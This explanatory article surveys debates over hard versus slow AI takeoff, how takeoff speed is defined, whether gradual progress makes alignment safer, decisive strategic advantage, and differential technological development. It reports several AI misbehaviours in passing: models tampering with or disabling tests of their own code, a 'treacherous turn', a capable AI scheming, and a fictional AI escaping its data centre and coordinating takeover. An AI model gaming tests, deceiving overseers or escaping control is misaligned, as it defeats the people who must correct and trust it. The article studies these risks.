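# Avoiding a hard takeoff in AI, and whether safety research can reduce the danger without slowing progress

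## What takeoff means: speed, smoothness and starting date

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is abrupt and lasts minutes to months, while a slow takeoff lasts years or longer. Many texts call a hard takeoff a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM", and a slow takeoff a "soft takeoff".

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, records wide agreement that a hard takeoff should be avoided because of its risks. People disagree about how to avoid it. Some think safety research can reduce the danger while development runs at full speed. Others want developers to slow or stop the most advanced work, and still others think slowing down makes matters worse. These camps often misunderstand one another, partly because they define takeoff differently.

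### Good and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea before it was called takeoff, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had already sketched the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he said the explosion might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

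Good's argument doesn't specify a speed. If each generation of machines took ten years to design its successor, ten generations would take a century. If the first generation took one year and each later one took half as long as its predecessor, all of them together would take no more than two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was bolder about the pace. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, progress would be much faster and would include creating still more intelligent entities in even less time. He compared this change to the advantage people have over evolution. Natural selection tests solutions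 slowly, whereas people can run through "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Faster minds would outpace people in a similar way. Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the future stop working, and he thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* distinguished soft takeoffs from hard ones. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might even dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". But a takeoff could be that fast and still come with warning, just as a rocket launch is over in minutes but follows months of visible preparation.

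### Four separate questions

Takeoff speed refers to how long takeoff lasts, and continuity refers to whether capability rises without sudden jumps. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats the two separately and describes continuity as a measure of surprise. In a continuous takeoff, people can extrapolate from earlier trends, however steep those trends are. A slow takeoff can still be discontinuous, for example if progress over twenty years comes in a few large breakthroughs with long flat stretches between them.

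A takeoff can also be fast and continuous. Suppose that AI improves simply because developers use more computing power to train it. Suppose also that the first system able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, figures given in a comment under the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. The gap is a factor of about 3.3. Developers who make their training runs 3.3 times larger each year cross it in one year, and those who make them ten times larger each year cross it in a little over six months. They could train models of every size in between, each slightly better than the last, so a chart of ability against computing power would show no jump. The second case is a hard takeoff when judged by speed alone, even though progress is smooth.

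Takeoffs also differ in what CeSIA calls polarity. In a unipolar takeoff, one company's system pulls away from all others, while in a multipolar takeoff many systems in many places advance together. Polarity was central to an early debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected no project to get so far ahead, but he still thought machine intelligence could make the whole economy double in months, with the growth spread across many owners and machines.

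Writers on AI discuss the starting date in terms of "timelines", meaning the time left until takeoff begins. Someone can have long timelines and still expect a hard takeoff. In the computing example, if 3 × 10³³ operations are far beyond what anybody can afford, takeoff may be decades away and still be over within a year of starting.

Even careful authors have conflated these questions. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an influential essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, opens by contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous and distributed acceleration, and calls the breakthrough a "fast takeoff". That label is about speed, but "breakthrough" is about continuity and "small group" is about the number of projects. Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, a phrasing Yudkowsky called disingenuous. The problem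 is that "sooner" here is relative to the arrival of superintelligence, whenever that happens. If superintelligence arrives in 2060, a slow takeoff might bring upheaval in the early 2050s, still decades away for a reader in 2018.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* blames the phrase "slow takeoff" for years of people arguing past each other. The same ambiguity had misled its author, who for a long time took the phrase to be a claim about calendar time. Several people who replied wanted to drop the paired labels and instead name a start, an end and a number of months or years.

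### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economy

Two definitions have become standard, and they measure different things.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), classifies takeoffs by how long they last. He measures from when an AI system roughly matches a representative human adult in general intellectual ability to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity. According to a note by Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

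Sources draw the boundaries between these categories differently, which matters when people compare forecasts. A ten-week takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but hard by the LessWrong wiki's, which counts anything from minutes to months as hard. A five-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and soft for Vinge.

Both ends of the interval that Bostrom measures are hard to locate. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the terms for them "very slippery", since it is hard to say how superhuman a mind is without saying what it can do in the world. She prefers to look at physical technology, such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She would measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

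Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. In a slow takeoff the same pattern holds at other scales, so an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling, and so on. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which has no modern precedent, and doubling in one year means growing by 100%. If output never doubles within a single year, there has been no takeoff in this sense.

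Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of past world output. He checked whether output had completed a doubling in at most 4*n* years before each doubling in *n* years began, and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are too sparse for much confidence. Every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow.

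The two measures can classify the same events in opposite ways. Suppose AI systems somewhat short of human level spread through industry and double world output in four years. One of them then reaches human level and becomes strongly superintelligent in three days, and output doubles again within the following year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's, because the ascent took three days. The reverse mismatch is also possible. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that humanity could pass a point of no return well before economic growth picks up, in which case output figures would reflect the decisive period too late.

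### A slow takeoff that feels abrupt

A worked example shows how little comfort the word "slow" offers. In the discussion of that same essay, one participant imagines output doubling in 15 years and then doubling again in 7. Apply those figures to the world economy, set output at 100 in year 0, and add a four-year doubling and a one-year doubling:

| Years | Time to double | Average growth per year | Output at the end |
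|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 15 years | 4.7% | 200 |
| 15 to 22 | 7 years | 10.4% | 400 |
| 22 to 26 | 4 years | 18.9% | 800 |
| 26 to 27 | 1 year | 100% | 1,600 |

This path passes Christiano's test. The four-year doubling is complete in year 26, and the one-year doubling starts only then. The path also meets the condition about eight-year and two-year doublings, because output completes an eight-year doubling by year 22 and the first two-year doubling begins late in year 24.

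To someone living through this scenario, growth in the first 15 years is brisk but needs no special explanation. The participant who proposed the first two doublings thought an observer would concede a change to a faster mode of growth only at the end of the seven-year doubling, in year 22. Four years later, when a student who enrolled in university that year might be graduating, the economy starts to double annually. By year 27 it is four times as large as it was in year 22, whereas the previous fourfold increase took 22 years.

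CeSIA quotes Christiano's description of a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but "10x-100x faster". If the Industrial Revolution lasted about 150 years, a slow takeoff would last about 18 months to 15 years.

How abrupt a takeoff seems also depends on who is observing it. Cotra notes that AI capability might climb rapidly but smoothly over several years, with engineers inside the companies watching each step. She thinks a graph of physical technology better shows how takeoff would feel to everybody else. On the fast view she describes, that graph stays nearly flat while the software improves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or less.

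### Research, feedback and overhang

The dispute over how to avoid a hard takeoff relies on a few more terms.

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Examples include a larger training run and a new training method that lets a model write longer programs without error. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing a model before release to see whether users can get it to give dangerous instructions, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. Some work is both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

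Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, if developers reward a programming model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests even though it can write working code, because the reward depends only on passing. Alignment researchers look for training and checking methods that prevent this.

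Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. A model might discover a way to train its successor with half the computing power, and the more capable successor might find a larger reduction. Good's machine that designs machines is the pure case, but the loop can begin while people still do most of the work. An intelligence explosion is a continually accelerating takeoff driven by this loop. CeSIA contrasts it with exponential growth, in which capability doubles every year, whereas in an explosion it might double in a month, then in a week, then in a day.

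An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or ideas that could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities once somebody finds a way to use it. Suppose the world's data centres could run a million copies of a human-level AI, but nobody yet knows how to write the program. On the day somebody writes it, a million copies could run. CeSIA calls this a hardware overhang, and describes a data overhang as a mass of training data that no existing algorithm can exploit. An overhang might also build up during a pause, if manufacturers kept making chips while developers were not allowed to train larger models.

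## Why a hard takeoff is widely thought more dangerous, and the doubts

The wide agreement that a hard takeoff should be avoided has less support than one might expect. The LessWrong wiki gives no reference for the sentence stating it. The same page credits Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec with the view that a soft takeoff would be safer and easier to engineer. An older copy, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, also names the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is not in the current text. The wiki also lists five people, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who wrote about whether a hard takeoff is feasible, which is a separate question from whether it would be bad.

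### How far the agreement extends

In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" and compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, which may leave no room for rational planning. He imagined one starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, or at the climax of an arms race. He was nervous but hopeful about a soft takeoff. Yet he also thought there were very good arguments that banning forms of research is futile. He preferred to encourage intelligence amplification, technology that helps people think better, because it might let researchers keep up with events even if it did nothing to slow them.

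For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen feared that it would amplify every other danger, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The researchers were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed, but almost all favoured making developers' work more transparent.

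We can't infer the whole field's views from this sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to talk, and 25 agreed. They found some through papers on self-improving AI and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They don't claim to have found a consensus. Sixteen of the interviews also contained doubts that technical constraints would allow explosive growth.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. Participants estimated the chance of several extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of world energy use in a single year. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI progress had become three times as fast. Both groups raised their estimates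 considerably, and by similar proportions. But the specialists' initial medians were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A superforecaster could therefore agree that faster progress is more dangerous and still think the danger very small. Some of the events, like the doubling of energy use, needn't be harmful in themselves.

Larger surveys have measured worry about AI in general. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one that received 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried respondents most. About 3% of the researchers named existential risk. More named the control or alignment of advanced AI, and many more worried about what people would do with AI outside the laboratory. An earlier poll of 2,778 researchers produced headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but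 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the poll may have been biased towards alarm. Neither survey measured which takeoff speed researchers would prefer. A researcher might worry most about disinformation today and still think an abrupt takeoff would be terrible.

Some people building the most advanced systems are also concerned about the pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September 2026 that AI would soon improve itself without human intervention. He called for "extreme caution" and feared that no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. OpenAI meanwhile wants to build an automated AI researcher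 in less than two years.

Most people who have thought about AI takeoff consider an abrupt one more dangerous than a gradual one. They agree much less about how dangerous it would be, how likely it is, or whether anyone should slow AI down to prevent it.

### Learning from weaker systems

The usual argument for a slow takeoff is that people can learn from mistakes while those mistakes still do little harm. CeSIA describes this as iterative refinement, in which developers find and correct problems with their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful. Suppose a programming model tampers with the tests for its own code. Engineers look for the cause, change the training and check whether the next, slightly better model still does it. If each round takes three months, engineers can complete twenty in a five-year takeoff but none in a five-week one.

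Clara Collier made a version of this argument in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If progress is continuous, she wrote, humanity has more than one chance to align AI. One of her examples was the chatbot known as Sydney, which produced jealous tirades after failing to persuade a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Developers had since made such overt hostility extremely rare, even though 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

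In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms of MIRI was unimpressed by this record, pointing out that overt hostility is only one way for a model to go wrong. Models still quietly disabled tests of their code, and some users had developed delusions in long exchanges with chatbots.

Even a good record with weak systems might not carry over to strong ones. Harms argues that an AI that clearly can't take over the world gains nothing by planning to, so its developers may never see such plans. The first system that could succeed might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, and twenty rounds of repairs on its predecessors would not have exposed the fault. Harms isn't sure this will happen. He finds it hard to judge whether the first dangerous superintelligence will closely resemble current models, and says the uncertainty makes him more worried.

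Engineers who have thoroughly tested one model have better grounds for predicting how the next will behave if it is only slightly more capable than if it is a thousand times more capable. But the risks of many small steps can add up. If each of a hundred upgrades carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%.

People may also get used to the upgrades. Each upgrade that goes well makes the next warning sound more alarmist, even though it reveals little about untested levels of capability. Users stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and firms that have reorganised around AI have their own reasons not to switch it off. A slow takeoff gives these habits years to form. A serious but limited accident might break them, as accidents at nuclear plants changed the public's view of nuclear power, but it would be unwise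 to rely on that.

### Whether alignment must work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual progress would not remove the central difficulty. They argue that humanity gets only one real test of alignment, because nobody could try again if a misaligned AI were strong enough to take over the world. Harms compares this to deflecting an asteroid discovered shortly before impact. Engineers would have decades of experience with spacecraft but only one attempt. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares it to landing on Mars. Tests on Earth only approximate the conditions there, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have failed because of something its engineers did not anticipate.

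This argument doesn't depend on speed. In the book's fictional takeover, nothing like an intelligence explosion occurs until after an AI has full control of the planet. Harms says the authors did this deliberately, to show that the danger doesn't require an explosion. He also rejects the idea that Yudkowsky considers present research irrelevant, and imagines him replying that it is insufficient. A decade of smooth progress might not be enough for a problem this hard when people can't learn from the failures that matter most.

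Collier replied in the comments that the story still needs a sudden jump. Its AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours overnight using a new method of scaling up its reasoning in parallel, and works out how to get past its training and escape from its data centre. The developers had contained earlier models with "clever tricks", and she asked why the lessons from those models would be useless for containing Sable if it differed from them only in degree. Her opponents answered that a difference of degree is enough. Current models sometimes rewrite tests to pass them, and a system with the same tendency and much more capacity to think would, in their view, find a way around its safeguards.

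Collier also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Takeover stories rely heavily on biological engineering, and biologists had told her that such work would need many rounds of real experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. There might be a wide range of ability between outperforming human experts and defeating everybody at once. The outcome in that range would depend on how people responded, alone or working with other AI systems.

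Much of this dispute is about what counts as a shot. If any AI ever becomes able to take over the world, there will be a first one, however fast or slow progress is. But people will understand it better beforehand if the last system they could safely get wrong was nearly as capable, and smooth progress makes that more likely. Harms accepts that a long, slow period with weaker AI would help, and would ideally like the world to go extremely slowly. Collier agrees that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objected to the book's certainty. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the related criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system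 exists.

### More time and more people for safety research

A longer takeoff could also make safety research more useful. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project comparing takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that early safety work may turn out not to apply, because nobody knows exactly what form advanced AI will take. During a slow takeoff, researchers would have a much better idea of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable.

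Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the number of people involved might matter even more. Once the danger seemed imminent, public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and researchers might do hundreds of times as much of it as had been done before. Extra people can't completely replace time, since nobody can test a remedy for a fault that hasn't been found. But a slow takeoff would also leave more time for steps that must happen in order, and they expected the amount of good work to outweigh the losses from doing so much of it in parallel.

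The forecast of public support is a guess, and concern has so far spread unevenly among researchers. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that he doubted most AI researchers even thought about automating AI research. Another said that academics who raised such themes risked looking like crackpots. Researchers at the leading companies, however, regularly discussed these themes at work, and their managers encouraged it.

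Attention also brings money to the people building the systems. The Straits Times reports that Inherent and Recursive Superintelligence, two startups working on recursive self-improvement, have raised US$50 million and US$650 million respectively. If a slow takeoff multiplied safety research by a hundred and capability research by a thousand, the extra safety work might help less than it seems to. Still, capability rises less each year in a slow takeoff, regardless of spending, so each year of safety research has fewer new capabilities to address.

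### Time for governments to react

Governments would have to do more than keep AI under human control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other decisions that an intelligence explosion would force, including what rights digital beings should have and who gets newly valuable resources in space. Existing institutions would have to make these decisions much faster than they were designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. A treaty that takes four years to negotiate could be completed during a six-year takeoff, but not during a six-week one.

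But governments can only react to what they know about, and much of a takeoff could happen out of sight. Twenty of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed clearly addressed what companies would do with models that can carry out AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The reasons were mostly commercial, since selling access helps a company's rivals and uses computing power that could go to its own research. One participant supposed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If a takeoff lasted three years inside a company and outsiders noticed it only in the last three months, governments would have only those months to react.

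Some interviewees expected less secrecy. They thought companies would have to sell their best models to earn enough revenue to satisfy investors. Seven interviewees suggested that governments might intervene to stop companies keeping the technology to themselves, and one of the seven imagined an FBI raid.

A gradual danger can also be harder to act on than a sudden one, even when people can see it. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had scientists review the safety of the Large Hadron Collider before switching it on. Both projects had a definite moment of risk, and people could demand a safety assessment before it. A slow takeoff may have no such moment, only a long series of releases, each much like the last.

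Field's interviewees described the same problem with red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it's supposed to mark. Another said that a line drawn too early would hold back beneficial work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it.

Many of the sceptics preferred requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and which models they use internally. Such rules wouldn't lengthen a takeoff, but they would let governments use more of the time available. They would help very little in a takeoff lasting a few days, because governments would barely have time to read the reports before it ended.

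### Many projects or one

In a hard takeoff, the first project to succeed might leave every other behind before anyone could respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to be multipolar, because competitors would have time to catch up and a commercial developer would probably license copies of its system to others. A multipolar outcome might keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while. It would also make the world less vulnerable to a flaw in any one system, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. They thought it unclear whether multipolar outcomes are better overall.

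There are good reasons for that hesitation. More developers means more competition and a greater chance that one of them takes a risk the others would refuse. The technology also spreads further, so more people can modify a safe system to make it unsafe. A well-behaved AI wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Having many AIs also doesn't give much protection if they act together. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told their story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the date when a joint change of strategy would succeed.

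A slow takeoff might not prevent one project from dominating. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a slow takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or the AI inside it, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take over the world if it chose to.

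He started from military history and measured military strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, he compared the Germany of 1939 with the whole world of about 1910. By this estimate, a thirty-year lead would have been enough for conquest. If history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

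Kokotajlo thought a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it could use all the discoveries that other projects published while keeping its own secret. He saw no reason for leaks and spying, which depend on people, to become 10 or 100 times more frequent. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Rivals could form a coalition against the leader, but he expected them to find sharing AI research harder than imposing a trade embargo, because research relies so much on a few talented people talking face to face.

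A few months later, Kokotajlo pointed out a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the number of secret discoveries a project holds with the time its rivals need to catch up. Suppose every project makes 10 discoveries a year and the leader has 30 that its nearest rival lacks, which is a three-year lead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, to 100 discoveries a year, and the leader still has only 30 extra discoveries, its rival can match them in less than four months. Kokotajlo estimated that conquest at that pace requires a three-year lead, or 300 discoveries.

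He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo wrote that his core argument now led to something close to the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

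He did not abandon the conclusion altogether. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagined the company, quite possibly already controlled by its own AI, gaining power over a government through lobbying and activism rather than war. Christiano, whom people often cite against the idea of a decisive lead, agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he didn't think this plausible for smaller entities such as companies.

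Protection against domination therefore comes from research being spread across many projects, which a slow takeoff does not guarantee. In 12 of the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers expected companies to keep their best research models private to stay ahead of competitors, which is the hoarding that Kokotajlo's leader would need.

### Smith's case against the question

The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than its participants think. If an explosion is possible, he reasons, AI will eventually reach the level that sets it off. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion, say from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring one about. He also doesn't expect alignment research to make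 an explosion safe, because human researchers would fall behind at once and the superintelligent AI would determine its own alignment.

This is a good objection to treating slower progress and a slower takeoff as the same thing. Slowing AI before it reaches the threshold lengthens timelines, but the takeoff that follows might be just as abrupt. Smith hasn't shown, however, that the length of the takeoff is unimportant. His own argument implies that it matters a great deal, because he says that slowing down might let alignment research catch up if progress stayed steady but would fail in a sudden explosion. He also assumes that whatever slows the approach to the threshold stops working beyond it. A limit on computing power, or a mandatory wait between generations of models, could continue during the takeoff if governments could enforce it.

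Smith also argues that an explosion might not look very different from what is already happening. In about three years, AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most domains within a fairly small number of years even at the present rate. He adds that people tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough, as they did with electricity, so even steady progress in AI may abruptly change one industry after another.

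This weakens the case for relaxing about a slow takeoff. If superhuman AI arrives after five years of steady improvement, a government that needs ten years to respond will be too late, just as it would have been in a hard takeoff. But a government that needs two years, or a research team that needs three, will have enough time.

### What the extra time has to be used for

An AI has to be aligned before it becomes unstoppable, however long the takeoff lasts. A longer takeoff mostly helps by giving people time to prepare, which they then have to use. Developers have to test the weaker systems and act on what they find, researchers have to do the additional work, and governments have to learn what the companies are doing. If people spent ten years just getting used to stronger AI, they would be about as exposed as they would be after ten weeks. But a ten-week takeoff would leave almost no time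 for these preparations, however well people behaved.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded from this that people should generally push towards a slow takeoff, because people would probably do far more safety work during one. But they also concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on preparing for a hard takeoff, where each contribution counts for more. Suppose the world has completed 1,000 person-years of safety research when takeoff begins, and that a hard takeoff leaves no time for more, while a slow one adds another 200,000. An extra 100 person-years of research today would then raise the total by 10% in the hard takeoff, but by only 0.05% in the slow one.

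A reader asked whether this depends on how difficult alignment is, and to some extent it does. If the problem takes 50,000 person-years to solve, the extra 100 person-years wouldn't be enough in a hard takeoff and wouldn't be needed in a slow one. The reply was that no existing argument about the difficulty is very robust, so people should take a wide range of possibilities seriously. That calls for only a modest adjustment, and early work probably still does more good where the total amount of work is small.

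The two conclusions can lead to opposite advice about how to build AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People concerned with safety had argued against it because it would be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal design, a serious handicap in a fast takeoff. But an opaque system may also have more difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer it. They were also uneasy about how much attention the safety community gave to recursive self-improvement, because advertising its power, even as a warning, might encourage somebody to build a self-improving system.

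## The view that safety research can reduce the danger at full speed

Safety researchers can prepare for a hard takeoff, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised, without anyone else slowing down. Some people think this work could be enough, or nearly enough, to make takeoff safe. They don't want to lose the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, and many doubt that anyone could stop its development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared AI in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to a bus that people can't stop but can steer.

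### What "without slowing progress" means

"Without slowing progress" can mean that no law restricts development, that safety work takes no people, money or computing power from capability research, or that no capability arrives later than it otherwise would.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and could release it the same week. Its managers instead spend three months checking it for signs of deception and release it in April. No law restricts the company, but every customer gets the new capability three months late. If the company planned to use the model to help build the next one, the next one may be late too.

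Moving resources to safety research can also cause delay. If a company gives safety researchers a fifth of its capability researchers' computing power, and progress is proportional to computing power, a model that would have taken 12 months to develop takes 15. The company could instead take the computing power from what it uses to serve customers, which would leave capability research unaffected.

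Amodei himself would accept some delay. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of that lead to understand their models before building truly powerful ones. The view is most plausible as a claim that research can remove most of the danger with only short, voluntary delays and no legal limits on development.

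### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, rather than slowing technology as a whole. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* introduced the term in 2002. He thought that somebody would probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban could be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. For example, governments could promote vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

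The EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes the proposal as an alternative to slowing all technology. Half of the proposal is to delay dangerous technologies, so it doesn't call for speeding everything up. Bostrom included even superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them against other threats.

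The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objected that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspected that few people would still call work on it protective, though he was coming to think it might be essential for protection. More broadly, he complained that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. For example, a country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive.

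Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They suggest looking for cases where changing the timing of one technology would reduce the risk from another, and they distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of each. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power station that does the damage. Seat belts are defensive because they protect people without changing the basic way a car works. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels. In AI, alignment research would produce safety technology, better computer security would be defensive, and a program that does one narrow job might substitute for a more general and dangerous system.

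Sandberg, who also worked on the 2022 paper, gives a good reason to favor speeding up protective technologies over holding back dangerous ones. Holding back only works if everyone does it, whereas a protective technology may need only one willing funder. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is about 35%. If ten funders could each pay for a protective technology, and each independently has only a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one pays is about 89%.

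The funder still has to pick the right technology. Sandberg says this is easier when the effects are direct, and harder with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are difficult to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, but he considers safety techniques the most plausible way to avoid its dangers, because people want powerful AI too much to give it up.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, broadened the idea into a programme called d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He first described it in an essay that Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority, because that authority may become the danger. He accepted that maximising profit wouldn't always produce such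 technologies, but Nielsen pointed out that he didn't specify how to make markets pay for them.

Buterin (2025), a prominent advocate of acceleration, would not rely on it alone if timelines were short. In *d/acc*, he answered the criticism he had found most compelling, which was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so people also have to slow down the dangerous work. He agreed enough to support legal liability for harm done with AI. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

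### Solving alignment in advance

The simplest way for safety research to keep up with AI progress would be to finish early. If researchers knew how to align a superintelligence before anyone could build one, a hard takeoff would be much less likely to end in loss of control. Developers would still have to use the solution, and governments would have little time to deal with the takeoff's other effects.

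The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this the "humans-only path". It could work if alignment turns out to be easy, or if timelines are long enough for a few people to do a lot of hard work. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone can count on either. Early solutions also may not fit the systems developers eventually build, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned.

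### Using AI to do safety research

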